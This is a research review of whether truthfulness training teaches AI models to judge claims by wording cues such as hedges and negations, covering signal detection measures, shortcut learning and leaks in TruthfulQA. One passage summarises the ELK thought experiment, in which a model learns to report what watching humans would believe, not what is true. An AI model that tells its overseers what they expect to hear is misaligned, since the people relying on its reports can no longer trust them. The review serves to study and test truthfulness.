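# Does truthfulness training teach AI models to judge claims by style?

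## The worry, and the terms needed to test it

Truthfulness training is any training meant to make an AI model favour true claims or reject false ones. Developers usually train the model on claims, answers or messages that people or other models have labelled true or false. Each example also has a tone, a length and a degree of certainty. Features like these are called style cues, and they can change while the factual claim stays the same. A model could learn to sort claims by these cues.

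The claim that water boils at a lower temperature on a high mountain than at sea level is true, and the claim that lightning never strikes the same place twice is false. A writer can state either claim plainly or with a hedge, which is wording that signals uncertainty.

| | Plain | Hedged |
|---|---|---|
| True | "Water boils at a lower temperature on a high mountain than at sea level." | "I'm not sure, but I think water boils at a lower temperature on a high mountain than at sea level." |
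| False | "Lightning never strikes the same place twice." | "I'm not sure, but I think lightning never strikes the same place twice." |

A model that judges by truth accepts both sentences about water and rejects both about lightning. A model that judges by wording rejects the hedged sentence about water and accepts the plain one about lightning, perhaps more readily with an added strengthener (wording that signals certainty, such as "definitely"). These two errors are easy to miss because the model gets the other two sentences right, and it would score perfectly on a test of only confident truths and hesitant falsehoods. Style would be a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but fails when the data change.

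### Kinds of truthfulness training

The simplest kind of truthfulness training produces a classifier, a model that takes in a claim or an article and returns a verdict. Its developers adjust it until the verdicts match the labels.

A reward model produces scores that are used to train another model. In *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024) built reward models to favour truth. They paired correct answers with incorrect ones from three public datasets and added random pairs from 4,000 machine-written facts and falsehoods. They warn that their models may have learned artifacts of the datasets rather than truth itself.

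Preference training relies on a grader, who may be a person. *Truthful AI* (2021) argued for reinforcement learning in which human evaluators penalise falsehoods, but acknowledged that evaluators can mislabel hard-to-check statements. According to the research summary in *EvidenceRL* (2026), human feedback often rewards plausibility over verifiability, and newer methods replace it with automated signals. The grader may also be another language model. In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, Yue and Vance (2026) gave a model 1 point for an answer its grader accepted, 0 for one the grader rejected and 0.5 for "I don't know". When the grader rewarded long answers, the model gave long answers to new questions in all eight runs, whereas a grader's factual knowledge corrected only about one new answer in a hundred. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues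 (2026) reproduced five published methods, some using fixed preference data and some live rewards, and concluded that the rewards favoured format, length or brevity over factuality.

Finally, developers can fine-tune a model on misinformation, pairing each item with the response they want. Raza, Qureshi and colleagues (2025), in *Just as Humans Need Vaccines, So Do Models*, mixed 1,611 fact-checked false claims, each with a correction, into a larger set of truthful answers. Kanaan, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Belief*, paired 249 false notices with refusals and 249 genuine ones with the requested action. *Unraveling Misinformation Propagation in LLM Reasoning* (2025) describes a model fine-tuned to correct a false premise in its first step of reasoning. Raza and colleagues argue that training should target patterns of style as well as individual claims. They list the "hedged assertion",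 such as "Some experts believe", among the marks of misinformation, although many true sentences also begin that way.

### False, deceptive, hedged, informal

Discussions of misinformation often conflate things that a test has to separate, starting with falsity and deception. A false statement is wrong about the world, while a deceptive one is meant to mislead. *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) is a benchmark of 817 questions that some people answer wrongly because they sincerely hold a misconception. The lightning sentence is an error of this sort, and people who believe it have no reason to sound evasive.

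Material can also look like misinformation without being false. Kanaan and colleagues had models write misleading narratives, kept those that a model grader found credible and shareable, and audited 150 of them. The auditors found 114 true, 28 unverifiable, 8 misleading and none verifiably false. A classifier trained on such texts under the label "misinformation" would mostly learn features other than falsity.

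Style needs the same care, because hedging, informality and emotional tone are separate features, even though they may appear together in a social-media post. "The available data may indicate a modest effect" is hedged and formal, while "lol it 100% works" is informal and unhedged. A furious headline can be as certain as a textbook. If an experimenter rewrites a formal, confident, neutral claim as a chatty, hesitant, anxious one and the model's verdict flips, the result shows that wording matters but not which of the changes mattered.

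Researchers who want to isolate hedging mostly use lists of words and phrases. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) counts words such as "seem", "might", "perhaps" and "unclear" as hedges and words such as "clearly" and "definitely" as boosters. It skips any of these words that closely follow a negation, so "not clearly" isn't counted as confidence. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) calls hedges "weakeners" and adds phrases of doubt or confidence, such as "I'm not sure" or "very confidently", to both correct and incorrect answers. Lists make an experiment repeatable, but they can't be complete because, as *Hedging*, a survey of the linguistic literature, points out, no expression is inherently a hedge and almost any can become one in context.

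A worse problem for a test of truth judgments is that some hedges change the claim. The survey distinguishes two kinds of hedge, following Prince, Frader and Bosk's study of how physicians talk to one another. "I think his feet were blue" contains a shield, which weakens the speaker's commitment but leaves the claim about the feet the same. "His feet were sort of blue" contains an approximator, which changes what colour the feet must be for the claim to be true. Likewise, "Mount Everest is 9,000 metres high" is false, and adding "I think" leaves the claim about its height false, but "Mount Everest is roughly 9,000 metres high" is reasonably accurate.

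"Might" and "may" fall between shields and approximators. They signal the speaker's doubt, as a shield does, but "X might be so" can be true when "X is so" is false. For example, "It might rain tomorrow" can be true even if tomorrow is dry. A tester who inserts "might" into a false claim and then marks acceptance as an error may be penalising a correct answer. The linguist Skelton objected that the line between shields and approximators is "sustainable only in the abstract", which may be right for ordinary conversation. An experimenter can still avoid the problem by putting "I'm not sure, but" in front of an otherwise unchanged sentence, and by reassessing the correct label whenever the hedge goes inside the claim.

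### Discrimination and response criterion

A model that accepts fewer falsehoods after training may have become better at telling true claims from false ones, or it may just have become harder to convince of anything. Signal detection theory, which psychologists first used to study perception, separates the two. *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) gives the standard account. A judge bases each decision on some inner quantity, here how true a claim seems, and says yes when it passes a cut-off, called the response criterion. True claims seem truer than false ones on average, but the two distributions overlap. Discrimination is the judge's ability to keep them apart, wherever the cut-off lies. Stanislaw and Todorov give the example of juries, where instructions about reasonable doubt change jurors' willingness to convict without changing their ability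 to tell the guilty from the innocent.

Call the acceptance of a true claim a hit and the acceptance of a false one a false alarm. Then

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

where z converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve, so that z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. A d′ of 0 means that the judge cannot tell true from false at all. A c of 0 means no lean either way, and a positive c means a lean towards rejection.

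Now give a model 100 true and 100 false claims, once before training and once after.

| | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 80 | 20 | 0.84 + 0.84 = 1.68 | 0 |
| After | 60 | 8 | 0.25 + 1.41 = 1.66 | 0.58 |

The model has become stricter without getting better at telling true claims from false ones. It accepts fewer than half as many falsehoods as before, but it also rejects 40 true claims where it used to reject 20. Its d′ has stayed near 1.7, and its share of correct verdicts has fallen from 80% to 76%.

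Something like this happens to people who play *Bad News*, an online game meant to "inoculate" them against misinformation. *Re-examining the bad news game* recounts a re-analysis of the available experiments, which found that in all but two cases the game made players stricter, meaning more inclined to judge any news false, without improving their discrimination of true and false news. The replications in *Mixed News about the Bad News Game* also support this finding. Raza and colleagues drew on the same theory of inoculation. They measure misinformation rejection as the share of 200 unseen false claims that a model rejects, which rose from 45.8% to 76.0% on average. Without a matching figure for true claims, readers can't tell how much of that rise comes from discrimination and how much from strictness.

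Instructions can also shift a model's criterion. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, gave 13 models safe and unsafe requests under different system prompts. The prompts mainly changed how willing the models were to refuse, with smaller and less consistent effects on how well they told the requests apart. The meaning of c's sign depends on which answer counts as "yes". Here refusal does, so a low c means readiness to refuse. In *Theory-Guided Deception Detection* (2026), models working from one theory of deception called more messages truthful, whether or not they were.

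Kanaan and colleagues warned Gemini-3.6-Flash about misinformation before it handled requests based on false or genuine notices. Harmful actions on false notices fell from 29% to 7%, and legitimate actions on genuine ones fell from 89% to 48%. If acting on a notice counts as accepting it, c rises from about −0.34 to 0.76, while d′ falls from about 1.8 to 1.4. With 196 notices of each kind, the drop in d′ could be noise, but there is no sign of a gain. The same warning did improve discrimination in the model's credibility ratings, so a model's ratings and actions need separate scores.

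The d′ formula assumes that both distributions are normal and have equal spread. Yes/no verdicts can't show whether that holds, and if it doesn't, d′ changes when the criterion does. If a model gives ratings or probabilities, testers can instead use AUC, the chance that the model rates a randomly chosen true claim above a randomly chosen false one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. If a model lowers all its ratings without changing their order, AUC stays the same. In the worked example, AUC is about 0.88 both before and after training, under the equal-spread assumption.

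### When the criterion depends on style

The worry about style is that a model applies a stricter standard to a claim because the claim sounds hesitant. A model that has become stricter about all claims will also reject more hedged truths, but it will reject more plainly stated truths too, which is a separate problem.

*Who Falls for Misinformation and Why?* (Hubeny, Nahon and colleagues, 2025) separates three reasons why people accept false claims: they cannot tell true from false, they accept most things, or they set a lower threshold for claims that suit their own views, whether or not those claims are true. The third reason closely parallels the worry about AI models, which is that they will set a lower threshold for confidently worded claims. For example, such a model might face fifty claims from each cell of the first table.

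| | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 45 of 50 | 17 of 50 | 1.69 | −0.43 |
| Hedged | 33 of 50 | 5 of 50 | 1.69 | 0.43 |
| All together | 78 of 100 | 22 of 100 | 1.54 | 0 |

The model rejects 17 hedged truths but only 5 plain ones, and accepts 17 plain falsehoods but only 5 hedged ones. The bottom row doesn't show these differences, so it looks harmless and close to the untrained model in the earlier example. Only a crossed test, in which true and false claims each appear in every style, can reveal them. Such a test can also reveal a lower d′ in one style, which would mean that the wording makes true and false claims harder for the model to tell apart.

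We cannot tell from verdicts alone whether a hedge raises the cut-off or makes the claim seem less true, because the counts would be the same either way. Wording can get mixed up with a model's evidence. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (2026) used the probability that models assign to an answer as a measure of how correct it seems to them. This measure clearly separated correct answers from random wrong ones, but barely separated them from the fluent wrong answers that the models had written themselves.

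Judging a claim by its style is sometimes reasonable. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) borrows from psychology the distinction between how valid a cue is and how a judge uses it. Where hesitant claims are false more often, hesitancy is a valid cue, and a model with no better evidence should use it. The model makes errors when it applies the same habit to claims for which the link is missing or reversed. Laubrock's own experiment tested judgments of authorship rather than truth. He added 2,000 correctly labelled judgments of whether news texts came from a human or an AI to a model's fine-tuning data. The model's answers improved on newspaper and textbook passages, but on chat messages, which have a different register (level of formality), it tended to mistake human writing for AI writing and AI writing for human writing. A general bias towards one answer cannot explain this reversal,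 because it would shift the answers for all texts in the same direction. On chat messages, the model must have been relying on evidence that pointed to the wrong answer.

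## Why training might teach style, and why it might not

### Shortcuts

Training adjusts a model until its outputs match the labels, and the model can use any feature that helps it match them. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a small network that learned to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did well on new pictures with the same layout but could only guess when the shapes moved, because it had learned to use position instead of shape. Both rules fit the training pictures, so the network could not have learned from them which rule its developers wanted.

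Developers usually test a model on examples set aside at random from the same dataset as its training examples. The test examples contain the same coincidences, so a model that relies on a shortcut passes. Only data that differ systematically from the training data can expose the shortcut. More data of the same kind won't necessarily help, because even very large real-world datasets usually contain many shortcuts, as Geirhos and colleagues point out.

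According to research reviewed in *One-Pixel Shortcut* (2022), networks also tend to learn easier features when those are enough to predict the labels. Wording seems to be one of these easier features, since a model can spot "I'm not sure" from the words alone but needs to know some physics to check a claim about boiling points.

The classic example in language comes from inference datasets. Each item pairs a premise with a hypothesis, and the model has to classify whether the hypothesis follows from the premise, contradicts it or does neither. Crowd workers wrote the hypotheses. For a premise about a woman selling bamboo sticks, the contradiction was that she is "not taking money for any of her sticks". Adding "not" is a quick way to write a contradiction, so a model can use the word to guess the label. *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (2018) reports that a simple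 classifier that never saw the premises still labelled a significant share of hypotheses correctly, far more than if it had always guessed the most common label. Who writes the hypotheses also matters. In *IndoNLI* (2021), an Indonesian dataset, the three words most typical of contradictions were all negations when lay people wrote the hypotheses, but only one of the top three was a negation when experts did.

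### How far a hedge should move a verdict

Position gave the right answer every time in the star and moon pictures, but hedging can only be a rough guide. Suppose half the claims in a training set are true, and hedges appear in 30% of the true claims and 60% of the false ones. A model with no knowledge could accept every plain claim and reject every hedged one, and it would be right about 70% of the true claims and 60% of the false ones, or 65% overall.

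A model with some knowledge should combine it with the wording. Bayes' rule shows how, using odds, which are the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false:

odds after seeing a hedge = odds before × (0.30 / 0.60) = odds before × 0.5

odds after seeing plain wording = odds before × (0.70 / 0.40) = odds before × 1.75

This form of the rule assumes that hedging is unrelated to how plausible the model already finds a claim, both among true claims and among false ones.

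If a model is 95% sure that a claim is true, its odds are 19 to 1. If a hedge halves those odds to 9.5 to 1, the model is still about 90% sure and accepts the claim. If the model starts out 55% sure, its odds are 1.22 to 1, and the same hedge lowers them to 0.61 to 1, or about 38%, so it rejects the claim.

| Probability from knowledge alone | If the claim is hedged | If the claim is plain |
|---|---|---|
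| 95% | 90% | 97% |
| 55% | 38% | 68% |
| 45% | 29% | 59% |
| 5% | 3% | 8% |

If a model accepts any claim it rates above 50%, hedging would make it reject claims it would otherwise rate between 50% and 67%. Plain wording would make it accept claims it would otherwise rate between 36% and 50%. For other claims, wording changes the model's confidence but not its verdict, so the harm should fall mainly on unfamiliar claims.

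It also depends on whether hedged claims are more likely to be false where people use the model. Suppose the model's knowledge favors the right verdict on 95% of familiar claims and 55% of unfamiliar ones, and its confidence matches those rates. The wording then decides every verdict on unfamiliar claims.

| Correct verdicts | Familiar claims | Unfamiliar claims |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge alone | 95% | 55% |
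| With style, hedges as in training | 95% | 65% |
| With style, hedges equally common in true and false claims | 95% | 50% |
| With style, correlation reversed | 95% | 35% |

The link between style and truth could plausibly reverse between training and use. A developer might train a model on social-media rumours, where "some people say" often introduces a falsehood. A user might then apply it to health claims, where researchers hedge sound findings and advertisers state false claims flatly. If the model had learned to distrust hedging, it would do worse than chance on the least familiar claims, and its score on familiar ones would not reveal the problem.

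Real models may not weigh evidence this carefully. *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026) describes an experiment in which two models, Gemma and Qwen, answered multiple-choice questions with a hint from a predictor whose reliability was stated. A hint from a predictor that does no better than chance should change nothing, and a hint from one that is always wrong should push the model away from the suggested answer. Both models moved substantially towards the suggested answer in both cases. If models overweight hedges in the same way, their judgments could suffer even on claims they know fairly well.

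### Groups of authors

Developers usually start truthfulness training with a model they have already trained to predict huge amounts of web text, a stage called pretraining. Two proposals describe how pretraining could prepare a model to connect style with truth.

Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023) propose in *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* that models group text by the kind of author who writes it. It's easier to predict the next sentence about vaccines if you know whether a health agency or a conspiracy site wrote it. Truthful authors share features, perhaps a formal style or agreement on certain facts, and Joshi and colleagues call such a group of authors a truthful persona. On this account, truthfulness training needn't teach a model new facts, because it can teach the model to answer as those authors would.

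To test this, Joshi and colleagues gave questions from TruthfulQA to the model Alpaca and trained a probe, a small classifier that takes a model's internal activations as input, to predict whether the coming answer would be true. The best probe used only the question and reached about 65% on F1, a score that balances missed cases against false alarms, which is better than guessing. They think the probe picked up the question's style or its false presuppositions, though the activations might also reflect whether the model knows the answer.

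They then fine-tuned Alpaca on true answers to most of the questions and tested it on the rest, which were factually unrelated. Truthful answers rose from 39% to 74% as judged by an automated grader, and from 32% to 58% as judged by the researchers. Fine-tuning on false answers lowered the automated grader's figure to 10%, and training on ordinary trivia questions produced no gain. The model therefore learned something general, but it may not have learned to recognize truth. As the researchers acknowledge, many TruthfulQA questions contain a false presupposition, and "no" is often the right answer. On 83 questions from another set of misconceptions, truthful answers rose only from 54% to 59%, well within the margin of error.

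A third experiment used small models trained from scratch on equations by invented authors. Each arithmetic operator had a true meaning and a false one. When some authors were truthful about every operator, the models treated a truthful author as truthful even about an operator that author had never used in training. When each author was truthful about different operators, the models showed no clear pattern. These results support the idea that models generalise from groups of authors, but every equation was labelled with its author's name, which real text often isn't. Joshi and colleagues leave open whether the features that define a persona in real models are spurious.

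Later work shows that a model can separate true from false statements without cues from wording. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, trained small models on pairs of bare statements that were either both correct or both random. The models memorised the facts within about 1,000 batches, but their activations separated true pairs from false ones only after about 7,500. This separation helped them predict the second statement from the first. False statements nearby, as well as style, can count against a claim in a full-sized model too. When the researchers gave Llama 3 8B two false sentences before a statement instead of two true ones, the correct ending became about four and a half times less probable.

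This kind of learning depends on consistency, and falsehoods can be consistent too. In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) trained models on maths problems that each appeared once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one in the same format. When the errors were random, the largest of the main models assigned 59% of the probability to the correct solution, where 50% would mean no preference. When the errors all followed one false rule, models of every size showed no preference for the truth. The problems were narrow and most of the models were small, but the result suggests that pretraining alone won't reliably favour truth over a consistent falsehood.

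### Sources that look reliable

The other proposal is that models learn which sources to trust and then absorb more from them. In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned a model on definitions from two imaginary sources, each marked by a random string of letters. A definition might say, for example, that "xyz" stands for Cleopatra. In the first stage, one source's definitions always agreed with questions and answers elsewhere in the data, and the other's never did. In the second stage, the model saw new definitions from both sources, with nothing to show which were right. When asked about the new names, the model relied more on definitions from the source that had been reliable. The researchers call this implicit meta-learning because ordinary training had changed how the model learned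 from later text.

The researchers then made the tags less dependable. When a tag predicted a definition's reliability only half the time, it made no difference. At 95%, the tag mattered more than whether the definition agreed with the rest of the data, which is what people who worry about style fear. However, the differences were small and the data were artificial. One unexplained result is that, on direct questions about what a name stood for, definitions with a new tag did better than those with the reliable tag. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) cites a separate experiment by Berglund and colleagues that also found more learning from reliable sources.

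In *Formality is Favored*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2024) tested something closer to style than random tags. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on biographies of 1,000 invented people, giving one set of facts about each person in one style and a conflicting set in another. Afterwards the model favoured the newspaper-style facts over the novel-style ones 63.9% of the time, and over the social-media ones 60.7% of the time. It also favoured correctly spelled texts over misspelled ones. The preference for newspapers over novels held even when the test sentences sounded like a novel.

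Li and colleagues suspected that models prefer styles whose content tends to agree with the rest of their training data. To test this, they added texts in a neutral style that supported either the newspapers' claims or the novels'. The preference for newspapers disappeared when the added texts supported both equally, and it reversed when they favoured the novels nine to one. This is good evidence that a style preference depends on the data and that developers can change it. However, the experiment tested which facts a model absorbs, not how it judges a claim in a prompt. It also compared registers, so it doesn't show whether hedges have the same effect.

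### Labels that follow what looks true

So far the labels have been correct. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report from the Alignment Research Center, consider what happens when the people who supply labels can be fooled. In their thought experiment, an AI system guards a diamond in a vault while people watch through a camera. Its developers train it to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?", using cases where the people are sure of the answer.

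Two ways of answering would fit this training. The system could translate what it has worked out about the vault into human terms, or it could predict what a person watching the video would believe. The report calls these the direct translator and the human simulator. They give the same answers as long as the people are right, so they score equally well in training. But if a thief tampers with the camera, the direct translator reports the theft, while the human simulator reports that the diamond is safe. If the labels contain even a few human mistakes, training favours the human simulator, because it reproduces them. Christiano and colleagues argue on theoretical grounds that nothing in this setup rules out the human simulator, though they don't claim that training would usually find it.

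The same reasoning applies to people who label claims. Suppose hedges appear in half of all claims, true and false alike. The labellers can check four claims in five and label those correctly. They judge the rest by how they sound, calling the hedged ones false and the plain ones true. Hedges will then appear in 40% of the claims labelled true and 60% of the claims labelled false, although hedging is unrelated to truth. A model that learns this pattern has learned to predict the labellers. This will raise its score on a test labelled by the same people, even if the test claims are new.

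Adding a penalty or bonus to the training doesn't easily solve the problem. Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes a proposal to reward systems whose answers vary more, on the theory that a human simulator would keep giving the same reassuring reply. But a human simulator could also vary its answers by picking at random among the possibilities a person would consider. Having labellers check claims against evidence addresses the cause more directly, but only for claims they can check.

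### The case for judging by style

Someone who knows nothing about a subject is right to trust an encyclopedia over fan fiction, and style is one way to tell them apart, so a model that ignored such cues would be gullible. Ahdritz and Kleiman (2025), in *The SMeL Test*, gave models invented documents in the style of encyclopedias, newspapers, forums and fan fiction, labelled with matching web addresses. The models could say which sources were better, but they gave the signs of a bad source too little weight. When their only relevant source was untrustworthy and they had instructions to ignore such sources, every model still repeated the source's claims more than 35% of the time, and most did so almost always.

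In the worked example, taking hedges into account raises accuracy on unfamiliar claims from 55% to 65%, as long as hedged claims are more often false. That correlation may well hold in use if it comes from how people write, for instance because they hedge when guessing. It is more likely to disappear if it comes from how developers assembled the dataset, for instance by taking the true claims from an encyclopedia and the false ones from a forum.

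Style also isn't always the easiest thing to learn. If a pretrained model's activations already separate true from false, as in the experiments by Ravfogel and colleagues, truthfulness training could use that separation. In the arithmetic experiments, Joshi and colleagues found that their model's activations contained both the true and the false answer to an equation, so training might only need to change which one the model outputs.

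Finally, style is less useful for judging claims when a model has learned more facts. Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues (2026), in *Information Discernment in Large Language Models*, asked 13 models questions with numerical answers, then told them that a news site gave a particular figure. When its first answer was right and the site's figure was wrong, GPT-5 kept its answer 92% of the time, while the much older GPT-3.5 Turbo did so 58% of the time. Larger and newer models were also better at moving their answers towards the truth.

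However, the models were no better at weighing sources. A site's popularity influenced them slightly more than its reliability did, and Ashkinaze and colleagues suspect that popularity is itself a shortcut. The models also made the best use of outside claims on subjects they already had good knowledge of. They are therefore weakest on unfamiliar claims, and pretraining cannot cover later events, which are a common subject of misinformation. Making models larger may not help either, since the preference for newspaper style over social media grew with model size in Li and colleagues' experiments, as did the effect of source tags in Krasheninnikov and colleagues'.

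### Where the two views part

Both views predict that hedges will flip some verdicts on unfamiliar claims, so flips of that kind can't decide between them. Other results can.

| | If training taught a shortcut | If the model uses style as reasonable evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Claims the model knew before training | Hedges flip many verdicts | Verdicts hold, and confidence falls slightly |
| The model receives solid evidence about the claim | The effect of wording persists | The effect of wording mostly disappears |
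| The model learns that hedges are no guide here | It still marks hedged claims down | It stops marking them down |
| Models with more knowledge | The effect shrinks little or not at all | The effect shrinks |

The comparison can be more exact when a model gives probabilities. In the worked example, a reasonable judge halves the odds that a hedged claim is true, however familiar the claim is. A hedge would have to cut the odds to less than a nineteenth of their original value to flip a verdict that the model holds at 95%, and a gap of 30% to 60% is too small to justify that.

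## Whether wording gives away the answer in truthfulness datasets

Truthfulness training can teach a style shortcut only if wording correlates with the labels in the training data. Researchers check for this with a text-only baseline, a simple classifier trained on the claims or answers without the question or evidence and tested on new items. If it clearly beats always guessing the most common label, the text alone carries information about the label. *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?* (2026), a comparison across several benchmarks, includes claim-only models for this purpose.

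### What a text-only baseline can show

A high score means that a shortcut is available, but a model that also receives the question or evidence may not use it. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, tested this on SNLI, an inference dataset of premises and hypotheses. When they trained the model RoBERTa on the hypotheses alone, it labelled 70% of new ones correctly, compared with about a third for guessing. When they trained it on the premises too, it reached 91%.

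Srikanth and Rudinger then took items that a hypothesis-only or word-counting model had labelled correctly and rewrote the premises so that the right label changed. For the hypothesis "A little girl is riding her ox in a desert", they moved the girl in the premise from a green field to the Sahara. RoBERTa got about 73% of the 300 rewritten SNLI items right, while a word-counting model got 16%. So RoBERTa was mostly using the premises, although it could have scored well on the original items without them. Srikanth and Rudinger call text-only baselines "agnostic warning signs". *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023) covered more tasks and found that some models rely on such shortcuts, depending on the task and data.

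Someone who knows the subject can often tell whether a claim is true just by reading it, whereas nobody can tell whether a hypothesis follows from a premise without seeing the premise. A large language model may therefore do well on a text-only test of a truthfulness dataset by using facts it learned in training. A classifier that only counts words and hedges can't use such facts, but it will miss any cue that its designers didn't think to count, so a low score doesn't prove that the wording contains no cues to the answer.

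### TruthfulQA and its multiple-choice version

Lin and colleagues wrote the TruthfulQA questions themselves. They first wrote questions they expected some people to get wrong, dropped those GPT-3 consistently got right, and kept 437. They then wrote 380 more without this filter. They took true answers from Wikipedia or a similar source, and looked for false ones there and by searching for misconceptions and superstitions. They also added variants of many answers so that a grader could match a model's free-form reply to a listed answer.

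Under the scoring rules for free-form replies, hedging mostly doesn't affect whether an answer counts as truthful. An answer that starts with "I'm not sure" is scored on whether the rest is right. However, "I have no comment" always counts as truthful.

The variants help give away the answer in the multiple-choice version, which offers one true answer among several false ones. *Gaming TruthfulQA* (Alex Turner, writing as TurnTrout, and Mark Kurzeja, 2025) showed that two tricks solve most of it without the question. The first is to eliminate any answer that implies another, since both would then have to be correct and only one can be. For example, "Jesus turned water into wine" implies "water can be turned into wine", so the first can be eliminated. The second trick is to pick the odd one out. When several options describe falling into a lake or drowning in it and one says that nothing happens,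 the one that says nothing happens is usually right.

A decision tree that combines the tricks could in theory reach 79.6% accuracy on a sample of 256 questions, where guessing gets about 22%. TurnTrout later noted a logical error that makes the 79.6% figure slightly too high. In practice, when the model Gemini applied the two rules, it got about two thirds right.

TruthfulQA's creators responded the same month with a binary version, which pairs one true answer with one false answer of similar length and format where possible. They also compared models' scores on the two versions. If models had been exploiting the extra options, capable models should have scored higher on the original version. Nearly all scored higher on the binary version, so the creators concluded that earlier results were probably valid. This is only mild reassurance, since guessing alone gets 50% with two options.

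TurnTrout's tricks depend on comparing options, so they don't help a model that judges one claim at a time. Cues within a single answer matter more for truthfulness training, and the binary version of TruthfulQA still has some. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) found that models can often answer popular multiple-choice benchmarks without the questions. Its fine-tuned model picked the true answer in 83% of the new TruthfulQA pairs (cited in *Judging by the Cover*, Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues, 2026), but it could have been using knowledge as well as wording.

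### Six surface features

Namjoo and colleagues tested whether answers could be labelled true or false without any knowledge of the world. They described each of the 1,580 answers in the binary version by six features: whether it opens with a negation, how many negation words it contains, its rate of hedging, its length in words, the average length of its words, and how varied its vocabulary is. A logistic regression on these features alone labelled 68.9% of the answers correctly, with an AUC of 0.715. The paper reports averages for four of the features.

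| | True answers | False answers |
|---|---|---|
| Open with a negation | 25% | 6% |
| Negation words per answer | 0.52 | 0.15 |
| Hedges per 100 words | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Words per answer | 9.4 | 8.6 |

Most of the predictive power comes from the two negation features. Without them, the AUC falls to 0.592. "Nothing" appears in 61 true answers and in no false ones. By the odds arithmetic in the previous section, an opening negation multiplies the odds that an answer is true by about four, which would be enough to make a model accept any answer it otherwise rates as more than 19% likely to be true.

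Namjoo and colleagues acknowledge that negation isn't entirely an artifact, since "no" is often the right answer to a TruthfulQA question. Favoring negated answers becomes a problem when a model does it on other subjects too.

Hedges are also associated with truth, but weakly. Removing the hedging feature lowers the AUC only from 0.715 to 0.707, largely because hedges are so rare. The averages imply about 40 hedges in the 790 true answers and 15 in the 790 false ones. The list of hedges contains words such as "often", "usually" and "may", but not "I'm not sure". Many of the listed words change the claim itself, and a writer who wants a sentence to be strictly true has good reason to add "usually". We can therefore learn little from these figures about how expressions of personal doubt relate to truth.

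### Removing the cues

Namjoo and colleagues also built a procedure, Audit-Prune, that removes the pairs most responsible for the leak. It gives each pair a score:

score = sum over the six features of (weight of the feature in the classifier) × (size of the gap between the pair's two answers)

The score uses the absolute values of both quantities and counts a gap only if it runs in the same direction as the dataset's average gap. A pair scores high if only the true answer opens with "No", but gets nothing for that feature if only the false answer does, because such a pair helps to balance the data.

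Audit-Prune removes the highest-scoring pair, refits the classifier, rescores the remaining pairs and repeats until the AUC is no higher than a chosen limit. It then restores any removed pair that doesn't push the AUC back over the limit. With a limit of 0.53, it kept 476 of the 790 pairs, and the classifier's accuracy on them was 52.2%. A version that ranked the pairs only once, without refitting, never got the AUC below 0.583.

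The cleaned set has a different mix of subjects from the original. It keeps 78 of the 100 pairs in the general "misconceptions" category but only 6 of the 22 about superstitions. This is probably because the right answer to a superstition question is so often that nothing happens.

The researchers then checked whether cleaning changed how 14 open models ranked. The rankings on the full and cleaned sets had a correlation of 0.915, where 1 would mean identical order. For random subsets of the same size, the correlation with the full set averaged 0.961, and 8% of them fell below 0.915. Cleaning therefore changed the rankings only a little more than removing pairs at random. This suggests that the cues didn't help some of these models much more than others, but they could still have raised every model's score by a similar amount, which wouldn't change the rankings.

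### Training on the cues

Another experiment by Namjoo and colleagues bears more directly on training. For each of nine small language and embedding models, they kept the model's internal representations of text fixed and trained a simple classifier on them to separate TruthfulQA's true answers from its false ones. They used the full set, the cleaned set and random subsets of the same size as the cleaned one. Each classifier then had to pick the true answer from each pair in two new sets of 131 pairs, which a language model wrote and the researchers checked against sources.

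In the first set, the cues are reversed. For example, the true answer to a question about juice cleanses is "Healthy organs eliminate toxins continuously without special diets." The false answer is longer, opens with "Nothing cleanses accumulated toxins like fresh juice" and includes the hedge "often". The second set, an independent comparison, covers neutral subjects such as animal biology and language. Its questions begin with words like "what" or "when", so "no" is rarely a natural answer. The model that wrote this set was not given TruthfulQA or the lists of cue words, and was told to ignore surface features.

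Five of the nine classifiers did significantly better on the reversed set after training on the cleaned data.

| Model under the classifier | Reversed cues: full training set | Reversed cues: cleaned | Ordinary wording: full training set | Ordinary wording: cleaned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 26.7% | 45.0% | 63.4% | 61.1% |
| BGE-large | 34.4% | 45.8% | 64.9% | 60.3% |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 42.7% | 63.4% | 64.1% | 61.8% |
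| Phi-3.5-mini | 43.5% | 58.0% | 61.1% | 67.2% |
| ModernBERT-base | 61.8% | 73.3% | 53.4% | 48.1% |

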